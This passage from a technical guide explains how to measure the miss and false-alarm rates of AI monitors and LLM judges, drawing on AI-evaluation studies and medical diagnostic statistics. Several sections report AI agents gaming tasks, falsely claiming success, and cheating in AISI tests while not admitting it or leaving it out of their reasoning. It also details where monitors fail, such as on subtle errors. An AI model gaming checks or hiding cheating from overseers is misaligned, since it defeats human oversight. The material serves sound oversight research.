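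A judge can also miss cases where an agent wrongly reports success. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), the best judge, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked customer-service runs by how likely they were to be false successes. The top 5% of its ranking contained 6% of the false successes, compared with about 5% for a random selection of the same size. A simple classifier based on word frequencies caught 51% when it flagged the same share of runs. The study recommends using even this classifier only to choose runs for human review, because too many of its flags are wrong for it to act alone.

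### Monitors that reject too much sound work

AI-written checking programs tend to show the opposite pattern. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write a program that checks solutions to each of 222 agent tasks, then ran the programs on 4,993 solutions the models had not seen. These included valid alternatives to the expected solution, ordinary errors and deliberate attempts to fool the checker.

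All 19 models wrote checkers that were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. The checkers rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions (sensitivity) and accepted 21% to 70% of valid ones (specificity).

| Model that wrote the checkers | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flag ratio | Pass ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.6% | 67.4% | 2.9 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.3% | 67.7% | 2.7 | 0.20 |
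| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.0% | 56.8% | 2.2 | 0.07 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 89.5% | 21.1% | 1.1 | 0.50 |

Some checkers crashed or ran out of time, and these ratios count every such case as an error. The true flag ratios may therefore be somewhat higher, and the true pass ratios somewhat lower.

A flag from one of these checkers is weak evidence largely because some of them reject every solution to their task. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker whose list of permitted operations left out a harmless query that the task allowed, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. GPT-6 Astra had tried to test the checker on a valid solution but had used up its budget for running code, and it submitted the checker anyway.

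Yin and colleagues found in the records of nine models that checkers that reject every solution produced 88–96% of the false rejections. If the share is 90% for GPT-6 Astra, about 29% of its checkers would reject everything. Without them, specificity would rise to about 95% and sensitivity would fall slightly to 92%, giving a flag ratio of about 20. The pass ratio would stay at 0.08, because a checker that rejects everything never issues a pass. An operator can find most of these checkers by running each one on a solution known to be correct.

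A judge model that reads evidence can also reject too much correct work. In the study of restaurant recommendations described earlier, Chen and colleagues found that longer accounts of an assistant's work made models reject more correct recommendations. When the reviews had no restaurant labels, the flag ratio fell from 2.5 with no account to 1.7 with a detailed one, while the pass ratio stayed at about 0.02 or less.

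For bad recommendations, the most detailed account falsely claimed that the assistant had checked the requirement that the recommendation broke. The models still caught the errors, and 98% of their correct rejections named the right requirement. Qwen3-Next-80B went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96%, so its rejections carried almost no information. Two Claude Opus models changed much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

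In about 60% of the false alarms without labels, the model's stated reason was that it could not tell which restaurant a review described. Labels eliminated that reason, but some models still rejected correct recommendations because no review confirmed a requirement. Qwen3-Next-80B's stated confidence did not help identify its false alarms. It averaged 94.4 out of 100 when the model wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

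The very low pass ratio depends partly on the test's design. The study used only 19 tasks, and the models always had the review that revealed the error. A judge may miss many more errors when it has to search for the evidence itself.

### Stronger solvers and harder problems

How well a monitor finds failures and confirms successes also depends on the system it checks. In *Variation in Verification*, 15 models answered problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The same models then judged all the answers without an answer key.

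The checkers accepted most correct answers whichever model had written them, with rates mostly above 70% and close to 100% for the strongest solvers. How often they rejected wrong answers depended much more on the solver. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger solver.

The pass ratio is at least the share of failures missed, so a pass from this checker left at least 32% of the original odds of failure when the weaker model wrote the answer, and at least 83% when the stronger model did. Its flags could still be useful. For example, if the checker wrongly rejected 2% of the stronger model's correct answers, its flag ratio would be 8.5.

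An answer that passes may still be more reliable when it comes from the stronger solver. Suppose the weaker solver fails half the time and the stronger one fails 10% of the time. At the lowest possible pass ratios, 24% of the weaker solver's passed answers would be wrong, compared with 8% of the stronger solver's. But the check would lower the stronger solver's failure rate only from 10% to 8%, so nearly all of the reliability would come from the solver.

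The researchers attribute this to stronger models making fewer obvious mistakes. They used another model to check 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic errors of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers, and found that these became less common as the solvers improved. In the individual cases they studied, a strong solver sometimes overlooked a possibility early on and then reasoned consistently from that mistake, producing a well-organised but wrong solution.

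Harder problems mainly make a checker's flags less reliable, whereas stronger solvers mainly make its passes less reliable. Checkers rejected more correct answers on harder problems, but the number of wrong answers they caught did not change consistently. They often solved the problem themselves and compared the answer with their own, so a checker that made a mistake could reject a correct answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of false alarms contained a mistake in the checker's own solution.

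Using a stronger checker helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% as checkers improved. When the solver was strong, GPT-4o was little better as a checker than a 7-billion-parameter model. Better prompts can sometimes replace a larger model. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), specialised prompts allowed Qwen3.5-35B to match Gemini 3.1 Pro at checking olympiad proofs.

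The main models in *Variation in Verification* are much less capable than current ones, but the effect of solver strength also appeared with two reasoning models as checkers and with the much larger Qwen3-235B. The reasoning models differed in that they caught more wrong answers on easier problems.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) points the same way, although it does not repeat the experiment. It measured how well seven models' justifications let three other models judge whether the answers were right. The most accurate of the seven, including Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3, tended to score among the lowest, mainly because of cases where their answers were wrong. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so neither study shows how large the effect is with today's best solvers and checkers.

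### One monitor with several profiles

A monitor's rates of misses and false alarms can change with the kind of failure, even if the model and its instructions stay the same. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 3,010 responses, paired so that each request had one response with misbehaviour and one without. Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54. Differences in criterion would produce this pattern, but the models also differed in discrimination, since some did worse than others on both measures.

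The next table gives the results for one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Some responses in the test followed a misleading cue in the prompt, such as a wrong answer presented as the official one. Others gamed the task, appearing to succeed by exploiting a loophole.

| Kind of failure | Failures missed | False alarm rate | Flag ratio | Pass ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 17% | 51% | 1.6 | 0.35 |
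| Insecure code | 59% | 29% | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| Following a cue in an answer | 54% | 5% | 9.2 | 0.57 |
| Following a cue in reasoning | 62% | 6% | 6.3 | 0.66 |
| Gaming a coding task | 49% | 35% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Gaming a question | 33% | 11% | 6.1 | 0.37 |

For harmful answers, the model's passes are more informative than its flags, but for answers that follow a cue, its flags are much more informative. An average over all six kinds would hide this difference.

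Training can improve a monitor's results on one kind of failure while worsening them on another. After Yang and colleagues trained the model on examples of insecure code, it caught all the insecure code in the test with a false alarm rate of 3%. But on gamed coding tasks it now missed 86% of failures, and its pass ratio rose to 0.91. An operator who tested it only on insecure code would greatly overestimate how reliably a pass indicates success on gamed tasks.

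Instructions also affect which errors monitors and judges make. When Yang and colleagues asked monitors to quote evidence for each flag, the monitors missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges averaged 96.5% accuracy across 60 designs. On answers that nearly agreed with the reference, however, some judges erred only by accepting wrong answers and others only by rejecting correct ones. Longer, more detailed prompts almost always made judges stricter, while reasoning effort changed neither accuracy nor leniency.

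Examples in a judge's prompt can skew it toward acceptance more than toward rejection. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the share of accepted answers among the examples given to a judge on two question sets. When three-quarters of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted 86% and 83% of answers, 29.5 and 19.5 percentage points more than human raters did. When three-quarters were rejections, its acceptance rate stayed within 1.5 points of the human rate. The study did not test a higher share of rejections.

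Leading models also differ in how strictly they judge. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on coding and research tasks. GPT-5.4 and Gemini became more permissive on research tasks, often accepting partial reasoning, while Claude remained strict about facts and formatting. Much of the difference comes from judges either accepting fragments of evidence as if they met the whole requirement or adding requirements that the task never stated.

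An operator should not assume that all of a monitor's flags are equally reliable, because reliability can depend on the type of defect reported. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) ran AI reviewers on clean copies of scientific papers and had a panel assess their criticisms. Among the frontier systems, the panel judged 3% of general criticisms clearly false. For criticisms of the mathematics, the figure was 30% in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine-learning papers. These percentages are shares of flags, not of sound cases, so they do not measure specificity.

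### Correct flags that point to the wrong step

A monitor can correctly flag that something is wrong and still misidentify the problem. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested eight models as monitors of physics reasoning. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had written 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 difficult questions. Physicists and other AI models helped identify the first false step, if any, in each solution. Errors appeared in 107 solutions, 24 of which still reached the correct answer.

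The monitors first read each solution without a reference answer. Five of the eight produced these results:

| Monitor | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flag ratio | Pass ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2% | 7.8% | 1.1 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.6% | 83.7% | 2.6 | 0.69 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.9% | 89.9% | 3.9 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 82.2% | 4.3 | 0.28 |
| Fable 5 | 72.6% | 96.1% | 19 | 0.29 |

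Fable 5 combined a strong flag with a weak pass. About 94% of the solutions it flagged contained errors, but so did about 19% of those it passed. The estimate of its flag ratio is rough because it raised only about five false alarms. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest sensitivity because it flagged nearly everything. It passed only about 13 solutions, too few to estimate its pass ratio reliably.

On average, the eight monitors flagged 62% of the faulty solutions. They also named the first false step in only 26% of the faulty solutions, or about 42% of those they flagged. Some of the other flags may be defensible, because when the human and AI reviewers each named a false step, they chose the same one only 51% of the time. Still, a reviewer who checks only the step named in a flag could find nothing wrong there and clear a faulty solution.

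Yeadon and colleagues then gave the monitors the correct final answer. Average sensitivity rose from 62% to 84% and specificity from 66% to 76%, which improved the flag ratio from 1.8 to 3.4 and the pass ratio from 0.58 to 0.22. Almost all the gain in sensitivity came from solutions with wrong answers. For the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, sensitivity changed by −8 percentage points (confidence interval −20 to +3). The share of faulty solutions in which monitors named the right step rose to only 38%.

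A rule that only compared final answers would score a balanced accuracy of 89% on this set, above the monitors' average of 80%, but it would pass every solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. A pass from a monitor with a reference answer can therefore be good evidence that the answer is right but poor evidence that the reasoning is sound.

To test how much the monitors relied on the reference answer, one experiment replaced it with a false one. When the false reference matched a solution's wrong answer, seven monitors flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these solutions than when they had the true answer. Fable 5 flagged 19% of them, compared with 83% when it had no reference. When the false reference contradicted a correct solution, the share of correct solutions the monitors flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new false alarms, they blamed a step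 in the reasoning rather than the conclusion.

Faulty references also occur by accident. The researchers closely reviewed 99 of the original benchmark questions and found 16 with reference answers that were wrong or physically defective. If a system learned to reproduce such an answer, a monitor given the same reference would be more likely to pass it.

### Signals that say little about the answer

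Some signals neither confirm success nor detect failure. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested the language model, with about 3 billion parameters, that Apple makes available to app developers on its devices. The model's reported confidence averaged around 99%, whether or not its answers were right.

The area under the ROC curve for the stated confidence, where guessing gives 0.5, was 0.47 when the software required structured answers. With free-form answers, it was 0.53 on factual questions and 0.52 on mathematics problems. No threshold on the stated confidence would produce a useful pass verdict. The researchers also trained a classifier on 15 features that a user could see, such as length, readability and hedging, and it reached 0.55.

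Measuring the agreement among five generated answers to the same question worked better, with an area of 0.75 for factual questions and 0.79 for mathematics. The researchers also tried withholding an answer when the generated answers disagreed. On 103 factual questions, this method withheld 72% of answers. Of the original answers, 57% were wrong, compared with 17% of those that remained.

If a withheld answer counts as flagged, these figures give a flag ratio of 2.0 and a pass ratio of 0.15. Agreement therefore confirmed answers better than disagreement detected errors. Only about 29 answers passed, so the pass ratio is uncertain. The method also cannot detect a mistake that the model repeats every time.

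A signal may be excellent at detecting something other than the failure that matters to the operator. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) studied probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The researchers gave small models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier result with a wrong one. The probes distinguished corrupted problems from clean ones almost perfectly, with an area under the curve above 0.98 for all five model variants.

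The same probes could not predict whether the corruption would lead to a wrong final answer. Among corrupted problems, the area under the curve was between 0.47 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. A probe's flag still carries a little information about the answer, because corruption lowered accuracy by 4–8 percentage points in the four standard models. But those models solved only 23–31% of the clean problems, so even when a probe correctly classified the context as clean, the answer would still be wrong at least 69% of the time.

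### Which monitors show which profile

When a monitor searches for a specific defect and rarely flags sound work, a flag tends to be stronger evidence than a pass. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports tests on three sets of mathematical proofs in which the operator allowed each method to reject no more than 5% of valid proofs. All the methods used gpt-oss-120b, which was deliberately chosen as a weak model for the task.

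On two of the sets, a single judgment from the model could meet this limit only by passing every proof. With 16 votes per proof, the model caught 36–69% of invalid proofs. OSVerify, which proposes possible errors and then checks each one, caught 58–85%. Its flag ratio was at least 12 on every set, while its pass ratio ranged from about 0.16 to 0.44. Each set had 35 to 50 valid proofs, so one or two false alarms were enough to reach the limit.

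The table compares these results with the other main profiles but does not rank the monitors, because the studies used different tasks and base rates.

| Kind of monitor | Flag ratio | Pass ratio | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge of open-ended feedback | about 6 | 0.78 | Flag |
| Frontier model looking for a false step (Fable 5) | 19 | 0.29 | Flag |
| Error search with false alarms limited to 5% (OSVerify) | 12 or more | 0.16–0.44 | Flag |
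| AI-written checking program (GPT-6 Astra) | 2.9 | 0.08 | Pass |
| Suspicious judge with all the evidence in view | 1.7–2.5 | 0.02 or less | Pass |
| Agreement between five answers | 2.0 | 0.15 | Pass |
| Stated confidence of a small model | about 1 | about 1 | Neither |

A pass is most reassuring when the monitor requires positive evidence for each part of the task and has access to all the relevant facts. But such a monitor also rejects valid work that takes an unexpected form or lacks explicit confirmation. Judges that give a general verdict are more likely to accept work that only looks complete.

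Using a more capable model does not necessarily make a pass stronger evidence than a failure. Fable 5, a frontier model, read arguments in search of a false step. It missed more than a quarter of the faulty arguments but rarely flagged a sound one. GPT-6 Astra, also a frontier model, wrote checking programs that had to allow for every valid solution. These programs accepted few invalid solutions but rejected nearly a third of the valid ones.

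## Measuring how much the monitor misses

An operator can't tell from normal operation how many failures a monitor misses, because people rarely recheck work that has passed. Published results for similar monitors are a poor guide, since error rates depend on the task and on the model that did the work. An operator can measure misses by running the monitor on cases with a known outcome, or by having people check a random sample of the cases it has passed. Most operators will need both methods. They can run many known failures, but these may be easier to spot than real ones. Any failures in the random sample are real, but there will be few of them.

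### Deciding what counts as a failure

Both methods need a written definition of failure and someone with the authority to apply it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, needed such a definition when it looked for cheating in its own tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) counts an action as cheating if it falls outside the task's scope or breaks its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. The definition does not require an intent to deceive, so reviewers can apply it to a record of actions without guessing at motives.

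The operator also has to choose a unit to count, such as an action, a session or a recurring problem. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand, and the automatic gate meant to catch its mistakes. In one batch of conversations, the gate caught two of the nine recurring problems that human review had found. In another, it caught none of 23 separate defects. The paper does not combine these results into one rate, because recurring problems and separate defects are different units.

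Human reviewers miss failures too. When two people independently labelled 80 of the agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine. They disagreed about eight conversations, and in seven of those, one of them had overlooked a real defect. If the monitor is scored against a single reviewer's labels, some of its misses will count as correct passes, and its sensitivity will look too high.

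Reviewers should not see the monitor's verdict before they decide. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) displayed the AI judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls human labels towards the verdict.

A statistic computed without correct labels can look the same whether or not a judge makes errors. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against ten-item checklists. KR-20, a common measure of internal consistency, was 0.522 for the model's marks and 0.523 for the correct marks, so it did not reveal the model's errors. Comparing the two sets of marks showed that the model accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. If a missing item counts as a failure, sensitivity was 89.6% and specificity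 99.9%.

### Testing on known cases

The operator should test the whole monitor as it runs in practice, including whatever turns a model's output into a flag. The judge model noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations with the ordering agent, but the gate failed none of them. The gate reacted only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule, and it never read the judge's notes or scores. Testing the judge model alone would have made the monitor look far better than it was.

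The test also needs a rule for unreadable verdicts. In Zhu's study, the software could not extract a full set of marks for 30 of the 210 answers. The error rate is 4.7% if those answers are left out and 18.3% if every missing mark counts as an error. If the deployed system lets a case through when the monitor's output is unreadable, the test should count that case as a pass.

Suppose the monitor in the running example flags 60 of 100 known failures and 10 of 500 known sound cases. The estimates are a sensitivity of 60% and a false alarm rate of 2%, but each has a margin of error:

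| | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 50–69% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 1.1–3.6% |

If sensitivity is exactly 60%, the flag ratio could be from about 16 to 55. If specificity is exactly 98%, the pass ratio could be from 0.32 to 0.51. Testing more sound cases would mainly narrow the range for the flag ratio, and testing more failures would narrow the range for the pass ratio. A team that wants to know how strongly a pass counts as evidence of success should therefore put most of its effort into collecting failures.

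These intervals assume that the cases are independent. Ten failures on one task provide less information than ten failures on different tasks, because the monitor may miss all ten for the same reason. In Zhu's study, three of the 13 questions accounted for 46 of the judge's 85 errors. Zhu therefore calculated intervals by resampling whole questions instead of single marks, which makes the intervals wider.

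### When the monitor misses nothing

A monitor that catches every known failure may still miss some in use. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explains how to put a limit on the rate, for surgeons who had reported series of operations without a serious complication. If the true miss rate is r, the chance of seeing no misses among n independent failures is (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

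- (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05
- r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley.

A monitor that misses none of 100 known failures could still have a miss rate of about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 failures without a miss. With one miss, the team needs about 475 failures to support the same claim, and with two, about 630. The team should choose the number in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good gives the monitor extra chances to pass.

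The rule also applies when a monitor catches no defects. The ordering agent's gate caught none of 23, so its sensitivity to similar defects is unlikely to be above 3 ÷ 23, or 13%.

A miss rate of 3% would give a pass ratio of about 0.03, which would make a pass very reassuring. But this calculation depends on the test failures being a random sample of the failures that occur in use, which is rarely the case.

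### Obvious failures and subtle ones

People build test sets from failures that somebody has already recognised, so the failures tend to be easy to recognise. Medicine has the same problem. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein investigated why many diagnostic tests had seemed promising but proved worthless. *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* attributes this partly to studies with too narrow a range of ill and healthy patients, which can make a test look better at both ruling a disease in and ruling it out. This is now called the spectrum effect. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a University of California, San Francisco course text, warns that it often arises when researchers recruit ill and healthy people separately. Teams that collect known failures and known sound cases for a monitor also select the two groups separately.

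In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain that a test most often misclassifies people close to the boundary between ill and healthy. A study that includes few such people will find few errors. Their example is a hypothetical test for bacterial infection, evaluated first on hospital patients with a known infection and controls from another clinic, then on the general population. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures, with 10% of patients infected.

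| | Hospital cases and controls | General population |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 97% | 72% |
| Specificity | 97% | 92% |
| Chance of infection after a positive result | 78% | 50% |
| Chance of infection after a negative result | 0.3% | 3.3% |

The flag ratio falls from 32 to 9 and the pass ratio rises from 0.03 to 0.30, so negative results lose most of their value and positive results lose some. An operator who tests a monitor only on obvious failures can likewise overestimate how much its passes mean.

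The remedy is to grade the test failures by subtlety and report sensitivity for each grade. The grades must not depend on whether the monitor caught the failure, or the result would be circular. They could instead be based on how long an expert needs to find the defect, or how much of the record the expert has to compare. Zhang and colleagues found that the ordering agent's gate did better on defects visible in a single message, such as an invented statistic, than on those that required remembering an order from several turns earlier.

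The operator can then weight the grades by how common they are in real use. In this invented example, the monitor catches 75% of the failures in the test set, but it would catch only 60% of real ones:

| Failures | Sensitivity | Share of test set | Share of real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 90% | 60% | 25% |
| Moderate | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| Subtle | 30% | 10% | 25% |

The last column has to come from failures in real use, including ones the monitor passed. Using only the failures it flagged would overstate the share that are obvious.

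The test set should also record which model produced each failure, because stronger models tend to make subtler errors. It should include failures from the model in use and, if possible, from a stronger one. If sensitivity is lower for the stronger model's failures, the operator should expect sensitivity to fall at the next upgrade. But dividing the set into too many groups leaves little evidence in each. Even if the monitor catches all 30 failures in a group, its miss rate could still be 10%.

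A monitor's error rate can depend as much on the subject matter as on how subtle the failure is. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one judge checked whether recommended items existed in three catalogues. It was wrong 2.3% of the time on films and 21.8% of the time on Amazon products.

### When people review only the flags

In the running example, the monitor flags 780 of 10,000 tasks. If reviewers check only those, they find 600 failures and 180 false alarms. The monitor caught every failure they know about, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. The 400 failures it missed are among the 9,220 tasks that nobody checked.

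Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, give the example of a scan for cancer that has spread. Doctors can biopsy a hotspot on the scan, but if there is none, they don't know where to biopsy. Someone auditing a case the monitor passed also has no suspected defect to start from, so checking it usually takes longer than reviewing a flag.

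Reviewing flags does give a correct failure rate among flagged cases, which is 77% here. The missing information concerns the passes, and a random sample can supply it. Suppose reviewers fully check 500 of the 9,220 passed tasks and find 22 failures:

- Failure rate among passed cases = 22 ÷ 500 = 4.4%
- Estimated misses = 0.044 × 9,220 = about 406
- Estimated sensitivity = 600 ÷ (600 + 406) = about 60%

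Allowing for chance in the sample, the monitor could have missed between 270 and 610 failures, which puts its sensitivity between 50% and 69%. In 1983, Begg and Greenes published this method of scaling up from the checked cases. De Groot and colleagues explain that it assumes only the test result affects which cases get checked.

User complaints do not meet that condition. If users complain about 20 passed tasks and 10 are failures, applying that 50% to all passed tasks would give 4,610 misses, more than ten times the true number. Complaints are useful for finding new kinds of failure, but not for estimating the rate.

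The check should also be equally thorough for flags and passes. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a simple test for elbow fractures in which patients with a positive result were to have an X-ray and those with a negative result a follow-up phone call. Some patients with a negative result had an X-ray anyway. When the researchers used those patients to correct the figures, the share of negative results that were right fell below the 97% needed to rule out a fracture safely. An operator would repeat this mistake by having an expert review flagged code but treating passed code as sound unless someone reports a problem.

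### How large an audit needs to be

Lawyers have long used audits of this kind. In a lawsuit, software may sort millions of documents and discard most of them as irrelevant. ACEDS, a professional body for specialists in this work, describes the elusion test as a check of a random sample of the discarded documents. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, which corresponds to the failure rate among cases the monitor passed.

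Grossman and Cormack (2020) point out in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* that a low elusion rate may mean only that relevant documents were rare to begin with. Evaluators therefore have to compare the estimated number of misses with the number of failures caught, as in the calculation above.

Custom can also lead to the wrong sample size. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), lawyers became fixated on samples of 2,399 documents because a sample that size estimates elusion to within two percentage points. If elusion is around 2%, that margin is as large as the rate itself, and although the real margin is narrower at low rates, it is still large compared with the rate. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) concludes that a sample of 385 or even 2,400 may expose a major failure but cannot guarantee success. Audits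 of AI monitors have the same limitation when failures are rare.

If only 1% of the 10,000 tasks fail, the monitor flags 60 failures and misses 40, so 0.4% of the 9,742 passed tasks are failures. An audit of 500 passed tasks would typically contain two failures, which is compatible with 11 to 141 misses overall and a sensitivity of 30% to 85%. Even if reviewers found no failures, the rule of three would allow a failure rate of up to 0.6%, or 58 misses, so the audit would show only that the monitor catches at least half of the failures.

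An operator can choose the sample size according to what the audit has to establish:

- **To show that the failure rate among passes is below a limit**, divide 3 by the limit. A limit of 0.1% requires 3,000 passed cases with no failures.
- **To estimate the number of misses to within about 20%**, plan to find about 100 failures. That takes about 2,300 passed cases if 4.3% are failures, and about 24,000 if 0.4% are.

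The second figure is larger than the whole batch, so the operator would have to combine audits from several batches. Estimating sensitivity from known failures takes less work here, provided that the failures are realistic.

Dividing the passed tasks into groups can make an audit more efficient. Suppose the 1,000 passed tasks with the highest scores contain 25 of the 40 misses. Checking 150 of them and 350 of the others, then scaling up the results for each group separately, would reduce the standard error of the estimate by about a sixth compared with a simple random sample of 500. The gain is modest because the other 8,742 tasks contribute most of the uncertainty. Failures that look exactly like sound work are no more common near the threshold than elsewhere, so the audit always needs a random sample of the low scores. Grouping by something the monitor does not use, such as task type or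 the harm a failure would cause, may be more useful.

An audit should also cover flags that reviewers have dismissed. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a 2026 article by a consultant who advises plaintiffs, gives an invented example with five million documents. Based on the discard pile alone, the process appears to have found 76% of the relevant documents. Correcting for the human reviewers' errors, as estimated from samples, lowers the figure to 37%. The article also quotes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave of a real regulatory matter. In that study, the estimate based on the discard pile alone was 100%, while an expert's blind review of a random sample from the whole collection gave 64%.

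Grossman and Cormack recommend sampling 400 documents that reviewers accepted, 400 that they rejected and 1,600 that the software discarded. An expert then labels all 2,400 in mixed order without knowing which group each came from. For a monitor, the three groups would be flags that reviewers confirmed, flags that they dismissed and cases that the monitor passed.

### From flag rate to failure rate

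Once both error rates are known, an operator can estimate the true failure rate from the flag rate alone. With b as the true failure rate, flags come from failures caught and sound cases wrongly flagged:

- Flag rate = b × Se + (1 − b) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for b gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for AI judges:

- b = (flag rate + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

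In the running example, the flag rate is 7.8%, and the estimate is (0.078 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.98 − 1), or 10%. The formula still works if only the base rate changes. When *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) made the share of good answers in the labelled set differ from that in the test set, the estimate's average error stayed below 0.7 percentage points.

The formula fails when sensitivity or specificity has changed since the operator measured it. Suppose 10% of tasks still fail, but the failures have become subtler and sensitivity has dropped to 40%. The flag rate falls to 5.8%. Using the old sensitivity and specificity, the operator would estimate that 6.6% of tasks fail, so failures would seem a third less common when their rate hasn't changed.

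Small changes in specificity matter more when failures are rare. If 1% of tasks fail and the false alarm rate has fallen from 2% to 1%, the flag rate is 1.6% and the formula gives a failure rate of −0.7%. A negative estimate can also come from too few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of four corrected rates for one catalogue were negative because the specificity estimate was based on three labelled items. If the monitor flags nothing, as with the ordering agent's gate, the formula can't recover the failure rate.

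The denominator is the Youden index, and dividing by it magnifies errors. An error of one percentage point in the flag rate becomes 1.7 points when the index is 0.58, and 10 points when it is 0.1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying one set of error rates to two models can reverse their ranking. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge's Youden index was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

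Fiedler had better results with PPI++, which starts from the accuracy in a labelled sample of each model's own answers and refines it with the judge's verdicts. PPI++ put Gemma ahead, though by about 15 points. An operator with a recent audit has a similar safeguard, because the audit and the reviewed flags together give the failure rate without assuming a sensitivity or specificity.

### AISI's count of cheating

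AISI's study of cheating combines several of these steps. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to use only permitted methods to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. An AI monitor read the full record of each attempt and labelled both the attempt and its individual actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated its miss rate on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat at least sometimes.

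AISI describes its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. The examples that people found by hand may be easier to detect than those nobody found, in which case the measured miss rate would be too low. The models' own accounts could not make up for the missed attempts, because the models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

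A count of flags is a lower bound on the number of failures only if misses outnumber false alarms. The monitor in the running example raises 780 flags when there are 1,000 failures, which is an undercount, but 258 flags when there are only 100 failures, which is a large overcount. AISI's work on reducing false alarms is therefore essential to its claim. If reviewers checked every flag by hand, the number of confirmed flags would be a lower bound whatever the false alarm rate, apart from the reviewers' mistakes.

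AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability results and says that, to its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in them. It acknowledges that this assurance is limited. Cheating that both the monitor and the reviewers missed would not appear in the record.

### Signs that a measurement is out of date

A small, continuous audit can show when the miss rate has changed. At 50 passed cases a week, reviewers in the running example would find about two failures a week, and a doubling of the rate would usually become apparent within a month or two. The operator should also measure both error rates again if any of these things happen:

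- The team changes the model that does the work, its instructions or its tools.
- The team changes the monitor's model, prompt or threshold, or the supplier updates the model.
- The flag rate or the share of flags that reviewers confirm moves sharply without a known reason.
- The Rogan–Gladen estimate is negative or disagrees with the latest audit by more than chance would explain.
- Users or auditors find a kind of failure that is not in the test set.
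- The monitor catches nearly everything in the test set while auditors still find misses, which suggests that the test failures are too easy or that developers have tuned the monitor to them.
- New rules or new reviewers change what counts as a failure.

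## Setting the thresholds for clearing, reviewing and blocking

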